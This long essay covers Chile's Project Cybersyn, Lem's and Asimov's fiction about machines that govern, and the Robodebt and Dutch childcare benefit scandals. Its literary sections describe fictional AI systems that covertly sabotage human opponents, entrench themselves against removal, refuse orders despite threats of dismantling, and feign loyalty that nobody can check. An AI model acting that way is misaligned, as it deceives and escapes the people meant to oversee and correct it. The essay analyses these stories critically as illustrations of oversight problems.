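Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidential election of 1970 and set out to bring socialism to Chile by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other private firms. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how quickly the government lost control of the takeovers. Workers seized some factories against the president's wishes, and less than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list. The government sent in new managers, called interventors, and the parties of the ruling coalition divided these posts equally. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to obey one from a rival party.

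The state development agency, CORFO, was responsible for the new companies. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held its third-highest post. As a student he had worked for Beer's consulting firm on a contract with Chilean industry, and he had read Beer's books. On 13 July 1971 Beer received a letter from Flores asking how to apply cybernetics to the nationalised companies. Raúl Espejo, who later directed the project in Chile, helped write the letter, according to Messer in *The Room That Was A Brain*. Beer answered that he would give up any of his existing contracts for the chance to take part. He and Flores met in London and, having no common language, spoke in a mixture of French, English and Latin.

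Beer reached Santiago on 4 November and explained his plan to Allende eight days later. Allende had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparison between an economy and a nervous system. He asked for a system that would decentralise, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. When Beer came to the top of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer told this story in his book *Brain of the Firm*, and Medina also interviewed the interpreter, the only other person in the room.

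### The viable system model

The diagram showed Beer's viable system model, which was meant to describe any organisation that can survive and adapt. The model has five levels, which would be as follows in a state-owned textile company with several mills.

1. System 1 consists of the mills. Each runs its own affairs, within limits that keep the whole company stable.
2. System 2 passes information between the mills and up to the director of operations. Beer compared it to the spinal cord.
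3. System 3 is the director of operations, who is responsible for the normal running of all the mills.
4. System 4 plans for the future. It also connects routine control with deliberate decisions, by calling in top management when the lower levels cannot solve a problem.
5. System 5 is the chief executive, in this case the interventor, who sets the company's direction and its production levels.

The first three levels work like the reflexes that Lem's Philonous found missing from central planning.

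The model also repeats at every scale. The textile company is a complete system, but it is one unit of system 1 for the committee that supervises the textile sector. The sector is one unit for CORFO, and so on up to the nation. The model was hard to apply to real companies. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, Espejo (2022) remembers the team wondering whether a finance department counted as an operating unit and whether quality control belonged to system 1, 3 or 4. Beer's book did not cover such questions. Most of the companies had nothing like system 4, and the team never got as far as reorganising them.

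### Following one indicator

Engineers visited the plants, drew flow charts of production and chose about five indicators for each plant, each with an acceptable range. One indicator was "social unease", measured by the share of workers absent on a given day.

Companies sent their figures once a day by telex, a machine that transmits typed text over telephone lines or radio links. Staff at the national computer company, ECOM, processed them on a mainframe. ECOM owned four mainframes but could spare time on only one, at first an IBM machine. When its queue grew to more than 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy Burroughs computer.

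A set of programs called Cyberstride processed the figures. They discarded those within the acceptable range and looked for signs of change in the rest, using a forecasting method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971. When a figure was unusual, the software estimated whether it was a one-off, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend.

A simplified calculation shows the principle. Suppose that a mill with 500 workers usually has about 20 absent, and that one Monday 40 stay away. Past experience suggests that a one-off is four times as likely as a lasting rise. On Tuesday 34 are absent. If daily figures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5, a figure of 34 is about 25 times as likely when the average has risen to 40 as when it has returned to 20. So

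odds of a lasting rise = 1/4 × 25 ≈ 6 to 1

and the software would issue a warning.

Under the plan, the warning went only to the interventor, who had a fixed time to deal with the problem as he saw fit. If he failed, the staff alerted the sector committee, then CORFO's general management, and finally the officials who met in the operations room. Beer called such alarms "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. He called choosing this recovery time "designing freedom", because a longer time gave the company more independence.

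The scheme applies Ashby's law of requisite variety. With five indicators from each of 100 plants, officials would receive 500 numbers a day, far more than they could act on. If 2 percent of the numbers left their normal range and the plants corrected nine out of ten of these problems themselves, only one a day would reach the officials.

### Late warnings and a missing safeguard

In practice the figures and reports took a few days to get through, which Espejo says the team called "almost real time". With a three-day delay, the interventor of the textile mill would hear on Friday about absences he could have counted on Monday. *Beer's ideas*, a web page on Beer's cybernetics, quotes a similar case. The manager of a cement factory realised he was about to run short of coal, travelled to the mine and solved the problem. Several days later he received a notice from Cybersyn about a possible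 coal shortage.

Managers who already knew what Cybersyn's delayed reports would show had little reason to send data, and Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered the frustration of having to remind them. Even with the delay, the reports were a great improvement for the government, which had previously waited six months for economic statistics. Cybersyn was therefore more useful to officials at the centre than to the plants, although Beer had designed its warnings to help the plants first.

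The private recovery time did not work as planned either. Benadof told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, cites a slightly different account from Medina's book, in which the staff alerted the company, the telex room and Espejo all at once. In both versions, CORFO could know about a problem before the interventor had time to solve it.

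The number of companies involved is also uncertain. In his annual message to Congress in May 1973, Allende said that the system included 26.7 percent of nationalised enterprises, or more than 100, and that these earned half of the sector's revenue. Medina says they were included "to some degree", so some may not have been sending figures regularly. In *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her book, she explains that a previous government had bought the often-mentioned 400 telex machines and left them in storage. That figure is therefore the number of machines the team had at the start, not the number of factories it connected.

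### The simulator and the operations room

CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator meant to let officials try out policies before adopting them. Beer called it "the government's experimental laboratory", which is close to the "experimental training ground" that Lem wanted for his cybernetic sociologists. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, did most of the work on it, using DYNAMO, a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DYNAMO programs advance in small time steps. For example, a program might calculate next month's stock of steel as this month's stock plus production minus use, then calculate the following month's stock from that result.

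The team tested the model against Chile's national statistics and got poor results, which they blamed on the statistics referring to different times. Nobody found out whether fresher data would have been enough, because the simulator never got beyond the experimental stage. Shalizi found no case in Medina's book of a decision-maker consulting the simulator. He also thinks it would have been extremely hard to connect this model of the whole economy to individual plants' figures on absences and raw materials.

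The operations room became the most famous part of the project. Seven chairs stood in a circle, surrounded by screens, and had large buttons instead of keyboards so that people who could not type could use them. Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer who advised on the project, compared the room to "a science fiction story" (introduction to Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy*). The screens showed slides and were not connected to a computer. Graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand. A prototype was ready in late December 1972 but never went into regular operation.

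| Component | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network between companies and CORFO | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Finding significant changes in the figures | Running, but with warnings days late |
| CHECO | Simulating economic policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | Displaying information for decisions | Prototype |

### The October 1972 strike

In October 1972 a truck owners' association with 40,000 members stopped work to protest against plans for a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in, aiming to bring the economy to a halt. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, with about 20 telex machines running at once. Officials learned from around 2,000 messages a day which roads were open, where fuel was short and which trucks they could still use. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy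 at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks whose drivers stayed loyal to the government.

With only 200 trucks, one for every 200 members of the association, the government could hardly have replaced the missing transport, but it could send the trucks where they were needed most. The strike ended with a political settlement that brought three senior military officers into Allende's cabinet. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive, while Shalizi argues more cautiously that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position. Nobody can say how much time, because telephones and telegrams would have carried many of the messages without it. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it produced a written record.

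People at both ends of the network typed what they had seen and decided what to do about it. They could report a blocked bridge even though no engineer had chosen blocked bridges as an indicator. Cyberstride, the simulator and the operations room, which did not yet exist, contributed nothing to the network's success.

Afterwards CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and shortages for the presidential palace. Flores believed his success during the strike also persuaded Allende to make him minister of the economy. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government used the network in the same way but could not stop people from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. By the middle of the month, 20 people had been killed.

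### Cybersyn and Lem's economic ruler

Cybersyn was much closer to what Lem recommended than to the machine he feared. Cyberstride could raise an alarm, but it could not dismiss workers, change prices or order coal. Engineers had set the acceptable ranges, and anyone trained in statistics could understand the method. When a warning arrived, people had to find the remedy, for instance by looking for another supplier.

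Beer did use black boxes, but they were the enterprises being managed. An official at CORFO knew a textile mill only by a few figures on its inputs and outputs, and could ask the mill's managers and workers what happened inside. In Lem's example, the black box does the governing, and nobody can explain its decisions.

This matters when a number has several possible causes. Absences at the mill might double because of influenza, a broken-down bus or a political protest, and Cyberstride would issue the same warning for each. A person could telephone the mill and find out the cause. Lem's black-box regulator would try one measure after another and keep whatever reduced absences, and if the cause was a protest, that might be intimidation.

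Like Lem's economic ruler, Cybersyn had incomplete information. It tracked the flow of materials and goods, but the government's worst problems came to be inflation, hoarding, the black market and political conflict. A factory's figures could all stay within their acceptable ranges while somebody sold its products illegally. Chileans knew about these problems from their own lives and the newspapers, so the system's users could allow for them, whereas nobody in Lem's example knows about the genetic mutations.

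Managers could also have sent in false figures, as managers did in the planned economies Lem knew. Shalizi thinks this would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important.

The project was an incomplete test of Lem's alternative because the simulator was the one part meant for studying possible policies. The parts that ran could only alert officials that something had changed.

### Worker participation or central control?

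Critics attacked the project as soon as the public heard of it. In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran an article about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and a month later the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. The British magazines *New Scientist* and *Science for People* also called the system too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert, did not believe anyone could have built such a system in a few months on Chile's equipment. He called the idea "beastly" and was glad it was "only a bad dream".

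Beer replied that the plants kept almost complete control of their operations, because outsiders would intervene only after the recovery time had run out. He wanted workers to use the system and said that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent his life working in it. The large buttons in the operations room would let workers' committees use it, and simpler rooms with blackboards were to follow in the factories. In a lecture in February 1973, he said that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

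Beer also proposed Project Cyberfolk, which would have put meters in a sample of homes so that people could show the government how pleased or displeased they were with a speech on television. A few prototypes existed. He expected the meters to make the government respond faster to the public, but a single dial gives little information about what people want. If the government saw only the average, an audience split equally between delight and fury would look the same as an indifferent one.

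Evidence from the factories mostly supports the critics on participation. The engineers had instructions to build their models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Raimundo Beca, the interventor at the appliance maker MADEMSA, gave a more encouraging account, saying that employees used the indicators to calculate bonuses and promote collective output. But Beca also ran ECOM, so he was not a typical manager, and MADEMSA dropped Cybersyn when he left.

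Medina finds a narrow idea of the worker in the operations room too. The room was intended for workers, but Beer wanted buttons partly to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Typing was one of the most common kinds of women's work.

Beer's model also limited the divisions' independence. He accepted that one division sometimes has to make sacrifices for the others, and that only the top level can settle such conflicts. Allende, who tended to equate his own leadership with rule by the people, also said that his government would always favour a centralised economy. Calling system 5 "the people" gave workers no additional power unless they could overrule or replace whoever occupied it.

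Much of the dispute concerns the recovery time, a number that anyone could change. A recovery time of two weeks lets a plant try to solve its own problems before others are alerted, but setting it to zero turns the same computer and programs into a tool of central supervision. The staff had in effect already done this when they alerted everybody at once, and no law prevented it. Medina points out that an official could have ended the plants' autonomy by walking down the hall from the telex room. The protection was therefore weak, though an official who sees a warning early does not necessarily interfere.

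In April 1973 Beer warned that if people took the invention apart and used only some of the tools, these "could become instruments of oppression". By then members of the Chilean opposition had written to congratulate him on the design, apart from its emphasis on workers, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems.

### Twenty-two months of evidence

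The project lasted 22 months. Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, less than 18 months before the coup. Meanwhile, the United States was cutting off Chile's credit and funding the opposition. The trial shows that a small team with one shared mainframe could gather figures from across a long country within days, and that a safeguard can lapse before a system is finished. It doesn't show whether workers would eventually have gained power, because their training programmes had barely begun.

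It also doesn't show whether Cybersyn made factories more productive. The 26.7 percent of enterprises in the system earned half of the sector's revenue, so on average each earned about 2.7 times as much as an enterprise outside it. Comparing the two groups would mostly have measured the difference between large and small companies. A fair test would have connected similar plants to the system at different, randomly chosen times, but no one had time to arrange that while the government was fighting to survive.

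Three days before the coup, Allende asked to have the operations room moved to the presidential palace, but it never got there. Officers of the new regime tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the room.

Espejo, who moved to Britain, argues that critics pay too much attention to the technology and that the lasting contribution was the viable system model. He and his students developed Cyberstride into a program called Cyberfilter. Large companies bought it but were more interested in his advice on how to organise themselves. In Uruguay, a team led by Victor Ganón used the program to track economic indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti, and Espejo was impressed by its influence on national decisions. But in Ganón's book about the project he found no discussion of how the model might balance power between the government and companies. The Uruguayans had taken one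 tool without the rest, which Beer had warned against. By Espejo's account, the result was a useful information system that left the organisation of the state largely unchanged.

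## Lem's stories about machines that order society

Cybersyn ended before anyone could see what decades under such a system would be like, but Lem could explore this in fiction. Several of his stories begin like an engineering problem. Somebody sets a goal and limits the permitted means, then receives a solution that achieves the goal within those limits but that nobody wanted.

### The citizens who became discs

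The clearest case is the Twenty-fourth Voyage of the space traveller Ijon Tichy. It belongs to the *Star Diaries* cycle, but in English it appears in a companion volume, *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* lists "Phools" as an alternative title.

Tichy lands on a planet where new machines have replaced the factory workers. Without wages, the workers cannot buy what the factories make, and they starve while goods pile up. The owners could give the goods away or change the system, but the planet's highest law is freedom, which includes an owner's freedom to do as he likes with his factory. They decide instead to hand power to a machine, which is to establish perfect order without forcing anybody. The machine builds a splendid palace and invites people in. They enter voluntarily, and it turns them into shiny discs, which it arranges in pleasant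 patterns across the planet.

The machine has ended unemployment and disorder, as it was asked to, without forcing anyone through the door. Its owners had not told it to keep the citizens alive, presumably because people don't think to specify that.

By Ashby's law, the discs are the easiest possible population to regulate. Suppose that each of 1,000 citizens can do any of eight things on a given day. Together they have a variety of 3,000 bits, and a regulator that had to respond differently to every combination would need the same variety. A disc that stays where it is has only one state, so 1,000 discs have a variety of zero bits and need no regulating. Lem's economic ruler would slightly reduce the variety of its population if it made people less intelligent.

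The ban on force was also weaker than it looked, because it kept people from being forced into the palace but did not require the machine to tell them what would happen inside. A rule requiring informed consent would have stopped this plan, although the machine might then have looked for people desperate enough to agree.

An online entry on *The Star Diaries* dates the story's first printing to 27 December 1953, more than three years before *Dialogues* and over a decade before *Summa Technologiae*. Lem therefore imagined a ruling machine going wrong before he published any theory of how one might work. The story could also be read as a satire on capitalism, which may have helped it with the Polish censors.

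### An adviser cleverer than the king

*The Cyberiad* (1965) is a book of comic fables about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robots who build machines to order. In the tale of the Perfect Adviser, Trurl builds an adviser of unlimited wisdom for King Mandrillion, who uses its advice to avoid paying him. Trurl cannot outwit the machine, so he attacks the king's trust in it by sending it harmless letters. The king suspects that they contain a secret code. The adviser can deny this, but a traitor would deny it too, and the king eventually has the machine taken apart.

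The king's difficulty has a simple mathematical form. When he hears the adviser declare its loyalty, he should revise his opinion by this rule:

odds of loyalty afterwards = odds before × (chance that a loyal adviser would say this ÷ chance that a disloyal one would)

If he thought loyalty nine times as likely as treason before the adviser declared loyalty, he should still think so afterwards, because a loyal adviser and a traitor would both certainly make that declaration. Good advice on small matters hardly helps either, since a clever traitor would give good advice until it mattered.

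Searching the letters makes things worse. Suppose a letter has 1,000 characters and the king's codebreakers read every second, third or fourth character and so on, forwards and backwards, looking for any of 200 suspicious five-letter words. There are about 249,000 places where such a word could appear. If the characters were random, the codebreakers would find, on average, about four of the words in a letter that contained no message.

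The adviser is a much better servant than the economic ruler, but King Mandrillion destroys it out of fear. An advisory body that cannot tell good plans from bad ones can likewise reject good ones. The king would need evidence that did not depend on what the adviser chose to tell him. Today's researchers can get a little such evidence by reading a model's internal states, but Mandrillion can only take the adviser apart with a screwdriver.

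### Government that nobody can see

Three of Lem's novels describe societies that control people without appearing to govern them. None of these societies has a single ruling machine, so they are closer to his idea of cryptocracy than to the electrocracy of *Summa*.

In *Eden* (1959), explorers crash on a planet and find an automatic factory that makes objects, melts them down and makes them again. Later they find mass graves. One of the inhabitants eventually reaches their ship, and through a translating machine they learn that the planet has a government that denies its own existence. It once tried to redesign the inhabitants' bodies, and the plan failed horribly. The authorities now deny there was ever a plan and say the victims have a disease.

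This government has solved the problem of public objections to its measures, which every regulator faces. People cannot veto a plan that officially never existed or remove rulers who officially do not exist. But this also harms the rulers, because a population that may not discuss the cause of a disaster cannot help to correct it. The explorers consider intervening but leave without doing so, because they understand too little of the society to know whether they would help it.

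*The Futurological Congress* (1971) starts with the water supply, like the fertility example in *Summa*. Tichy is attending a conference in a Costa Rican hotel when he drinks tap water containing a drug that makes people benevolent. After a riot and heavier chemical attacks, doctors freeze him, and he wakes in 2039 in a world of apparent luxury, where people take drugs for every mood and belief. A professor gives him an antidote to drugs he hasn't been told about, and the elegant restaurant around him turns into a bare concrete shelter and his meal into an unappetising gruel. Stronger antidotes reveal still worse conditions. A man who helps run the deception defends it as merciful, because the planet is overcrowded and freezing and nobody can save it.

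SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* connects the novel with "phantomatics", Lem's term in *Summa* for the technology of illusory existence. The novel also shows what can happen if a government regulates satisfaction. Suppose the government measures success by asking people how content they are on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is 4. Better food and housing might raise this to 7 after years of work, while a drug could raise it to 9 by the evening. From the survey, the government would learn only that the drug gets the higher score. Lem complicates the story by having Tichy wake up in the sewer under the hotel, so the whole future may have been a hallucination, and neither the citizens nor the reader can be certain that no further illusion remains.

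Lem had already made fun of a gentler drug in "Altruizine", a story in *The Cyberiad*. The drug makes everyone nearby feel what a person feels, which ought to make people kind. Klapaucius supplies it to Bonhomius, a hermit who wants to bring about universal happiness, and Bonhomius gives it to some unsuspecting villagers. Sharing a sufferer's pain gives them a stronger reason to end it, as Bonhomius hoped, but they find it quicker to drive him away, where they can no longer feel it, than to cure him.

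In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), one country on the planet Entia has surrounded its citizens with an "ethicsphere". Countless tiny devices, spread through the environment like dust, make it physically impossible to harm another person. Someone who tries to hit his neighbour cannot land the blow. This is the most attractive of Lem's systems, since nobody lies to the citizens about it and it does protect them. Many of them still resent it, and some try ingenious ways of getting round it.

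A system like this could make many mistakes even if it were very accurate. In a country of 10 million people who each perform 1,000 acts a day, the devices would have to judge 10 billion acts. If they were wrong about one in a million, they would wrongly block or permit 10,000 acts every day. They would also need a definition of harm that let surgeons cut people open and dentists hurt them. If the devices stopped only physical injury, an employer could still ruin a family by dismissing someone, which was the kind of harm Lem's steel mill did. If they stopped that as well, they would be running the economy.

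The ethicsphere also changes what good behaviour means. A man who cannot hit his neighbour gets no credit for restraint, and neither he nor anyone else can find out whether he would have held back. Defenders of the system could reasonably answer that the neighbour cares more about not being hit. Lem gives readers reasons to dislike life in the ethicsphere, but those who have suffered violence may still prefer it.

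### The strategist that lost interest

In these stories the control works, at least for a time, but in "Golem XIV" the machine that is supposed to take control declines. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents the story as a foreword that a fictional scientist, Irving Creve, writes in 2027 for a book of lectures by a supercomputer.

According to Creve, American planners in the 1980s wanted to automate the highest military, political and economic decisions, a plan later called the "Sole-Strategist Idea". Congress set up a board and gave it $19 billion for its first year. After 2000 its engineers stopped building each new computer by hand and let successive designs evolve inside a national computer network at night. The network produced 65 generations in about ten years.

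To keep the machines obedient, the designers gave them rigid values, such as the national interest and submission to the President. They built these values in rather than teaching them as an ethical code, because anyone who can learn a code can also reconsider it. Evolution built the sexual urge into people in the same way, and a person cannot simply decide to abolish it. A professor named Patch warned that a sufficiently intelligent machine might question even these values and, if it could not oppose an order directly, would oppose it indirectly. The White House dismissed the warning, and tests seemed to prove the White House right. A computer built in 2019 to have "unimpeachable morals" resisted every attempt to subvert it, and a year later Golem VI won the Atlantic alliance's war games.

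A later model, Golem XII, refused to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and insulted three members of a Senate commission. The army dismantled it. Golem XIV told a meeting of experts that it had no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, even when they threatened to dismantle it too. Its more powerful successor, Honest Annie, received nine months of education and then stopped answering. The United States had spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", called luminal because they ran on light.

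The sequence of tests is the part of the satire most relevant to Lem's argument about regulators. Each test was sound evidence about the machine that took it, but the officials treated it as evidence about the next machine, which was more intelligent. Patch expected greater intelligence to loosen the built-in values.

Creve assures his readers that Golem has no interest in power, so humanity is in no danger from such machines. But he also says that Golem can adopt any personality it likes and that its behaviour is unpredictable, which weakens this reassurance. If Golem can appear to be anyone, its apparent lack of ambition is no better evidence than the Perfect Adviser's declaration of loyalty.

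Asking Golem to explain itself would not help much. The same collection contains sample pages from an imaginary encyclopaedia, with an entry on languages more compact than any human one. Nothing about a sentence in the language Golem mostly uses is secret, but its exact translation into ordinary words would take about 135 years to say, longer than a human life. People would have to understand the translation to shorten it, but they cannot understand it until somebody has shortened it. The sentence is a comic version of the four-gigabyte table that a person would need 34 years to read.

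### Asimov's benevolent machines

Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, had described machines that run the economy successfully in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his book *I, Robot*. In 2052, four computers called the Machines guide the economies of the world's four regions, and war and unemployment have disappeared. No one can check the Machines' work, because mathematicians designed a brain to help them design a better one and repeated the process ten times.

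Then small errors appear. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement who hold important posts in the affected businesses are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin disagrees. She argues that the Machines would detect any disobedience and allow for it in their next instructions, so they must be causing the errors deliberately, with just enough disruption to remove their opponents from their posts.

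Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Calvin concludes that the Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole. They must protect themselves because humanity needs them, and they do so as gently as they can. They do not explain themselves, because the explanation might hurt people. Calvin is delighted by this idea, but Byerley finds it horrible.

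Almost every feature of the world in Asimov's story appears in Lem's case against the economic ruler. The Machines are too complex to check, hide their real measures, harm some people for the sake of others and have made themselves impossible to remove. Asimov and Lem differ about whether designers can make a goal permanent. In Asimov's story the First Law survives ten rounds of redesign and even improves, while the built-in obedience of Lem's Golems disappears after a few models. Neither writer had evidence, since nobody had yet built such a machine.

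Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, argues that Asimov's robots cannot be models of human social behaviour, if only because they are entirely predictable. That description does not fit the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" very well. Calvin is confident about the Machines' goals, but neither she nor anyone else foresaw that they would start sabotaging canals.

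Calvin's confidence also depends on the First Law, not on anything the Machines have done. Machines that wanted power for its own sake would get rid of their opponents in the same way and be just as unwilling to explain. She is in the same position as King Mandrillion, except that she decides to trust the Machines.

### Reading *The Cyberiad* as a warning

Some philosophers treat Lem's fables as direct warnings about artificial intelligence. In *The Future of AI*, Krzanowski and Polak (2021) draw lessons from five stories in *The Cyberiad*, which they consider more specific than the warnings of well-known figures in technology.

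Krzanowski and Polak's best example is "How the World Was Saved". Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter *n*. When told to do nothing, it starts to produce nothingness by removing things from the universe. After it stops, it can restore only things that begin with *n*, such as nonsense and narrow-mindedness, so the world remains full of holes. Krzanowski and Polak conclude that harmless-looking technology can do irreversible damage and that engineers cannot foresee everything it will do. The story supports the first lesson well, because ordering the machine to stop does not bring back what it has already removed, and any safety brake has the same weakness.

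Krzanowski and Polak read too much into "Trurl's Machine", in which an enormous thinking machine insists that two and two make seven and chases its builder when he insults it. They infer that a sufficiently complex system will *always* be beyond human understanding and control. One comic machine cannot establish a law about all complex systems, and this one is not mysterious, since everybody can see that it is wrong. Barnouw more carefully points out that the machine is independent of its maker but not of its surroundings, and that the maker remains responsible for how the machine and its surroundings interact.

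Krzanowski and Polak also discuss the pirate Pugg, who robs travellers of information. Trurl and Klapaucius escape by building him a device that extracts facts from the movement of atoms and prints them endlessly, until he is buried in paper. Krzanowski and Polak call the facts relevant and compare Pugg's fate with that of people who use the internet, but in Lem's story the facts are true and useless. A similar problem could arise with the economic ruler, which has to publish every change it intends to make. It could obey this rule by publishing a million changes a day, and the advisory body would be no better informed than if it had published none.

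They end by recommending a "red button and someone to control it", and they think the robot builders Trurl and Klapaucius play that controlling role in the stories. But the two builders cause most of the disasters they have to stop. Barnouw describes them as engineers who are certain they know what happiness is and only need to work out how to deliver it. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, in an essay summarised in *Article Abstracts* (1986), finds a similar presumption of the intellect throughout *The Star Diaries*. If Barnouw and Jarzębski are right, the person at the button may need as much supervision as the machine.

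*The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, another story from *The Cyberiad*, is relevant to Lem's own alternative to ruling machines. Trurl meets a deposed tyrant who wants subjects to rule. To satisfy the tyrant without endangering anybody, Trurl builds a tiny kingdom in a box, with inhabitants who are born, fall in love, rebel and die. He is proud of it until Klapaucius objects that subjects who behave in every way as if they suffer really do suffer, however small they are. By the time Trurl and Klapaucius return to free them, the inhabitants have overthrown the tyrant and shot him into orbit.

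Lem had proposed that cybernetic sociologists experiment on model societies to spare real ones. Most people do not worry about harming the inhabitants of today's simple simulations. But a model becomes more useful for testing policies as its inhabitants become more like people, and if Klapaucius is right, experiments on them will at some point need the same justification as experiments on the public.

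### What satire can and cannot show

A single story can refute a general claim, even if it is fictional, as long as it is coherent. The discs are a counterexample to the belief that a machine which fulfils its instructions must give its owners what they want. The story also shows where the instruction failed, which an official could use. Before giving a machine a goal, a ministry could ask a few inventive people to find the most horrible plan that would satisfy the goal's wording.

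Stories are almost no evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Lem chose how each of his ended, and few people would have read one about a regulator that ran the waterworks competently for forty years. If nine out of ten fictional machines bring disaster, that reflects what writers and readers enjoy. Asimov's happy ending is weak evidence for the same reason.

Good stories can also distort people's sense of what is likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations that year. The combination cannot be more probable than the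 suspension alone, but the forecasters gave it an average probability of 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and so made a better story. Lem's palace, discs and patterns likewise make his imagined futures seem more likely to a reader, although each added detail makes that particular future less probable.

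## Automated decisions in government and the gradual transfer of control

Real governments have handed decisions to machines less dramatically than the governments in Lem's stories, mostly in offices that pay benefits and look for fraud. Three of these systems did so much damage that inquiries and lawsuits later revealed a good deal about how they worked. Unlike the Polish profiling system, which limited the help unemployed people could get, these three also took money from people who had done nothing wrong.

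### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits from people who it believed had received too much. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's banking and insurance regulator, the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". A person's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. The scheme therefore spread the year's income evenly:

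assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

A simplified example shows how averaging could produce a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for the other 13 at $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. She has received what she was owed. Averaging her annual income gives $800 for every fortnight, which cuts her entitlement to 500 − 0.5 × 650 = $175, so she appears to owe 13 × $325 = $4,225. If she had earned $800 every fortnight and concealed it, her annual income would have been the same and the debt would have been correct.

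Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, writes Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the official inquiry, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). People who disputed a debt had to disprove it themselves, if necessary with years-old payslips.

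*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. The Prime Minister's government had promised the inquiry in its election campaign, and its opponents had run the scheme, so the lower and more detailed estimate is safer.

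Many people could have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers advised internally in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not appeal them, so each ruling helped one person and left the method in use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found it unlawful, and cancelled the averaged debts in 2020.

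### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system did include a program that learned. Parents in the Netherlands can reclaim part of their childcare costs, up to 96 percent if their income is low. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model adjusted itself from experience and used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its inputs. If an application's score was high enough, the authorities suspended payments and passed the file to an official, who could not see what information had produced the score.

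Fixed rules then caused much of the harm. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid part of their own contribution late, the authorities could reclaim everything. If two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and make the same small mistake, the poorer one, which gets 96 percent back, has to repay €14,400, while the richer one has to repay €5,000. The authorities also recorded anyone they had labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. They did not check whether this was true, and the family could then not pay in instalments. The threshold served only to process thousands of requests faster. Officials also had a financial motive, because the fraud detection had to recover enough money to pay for itself.

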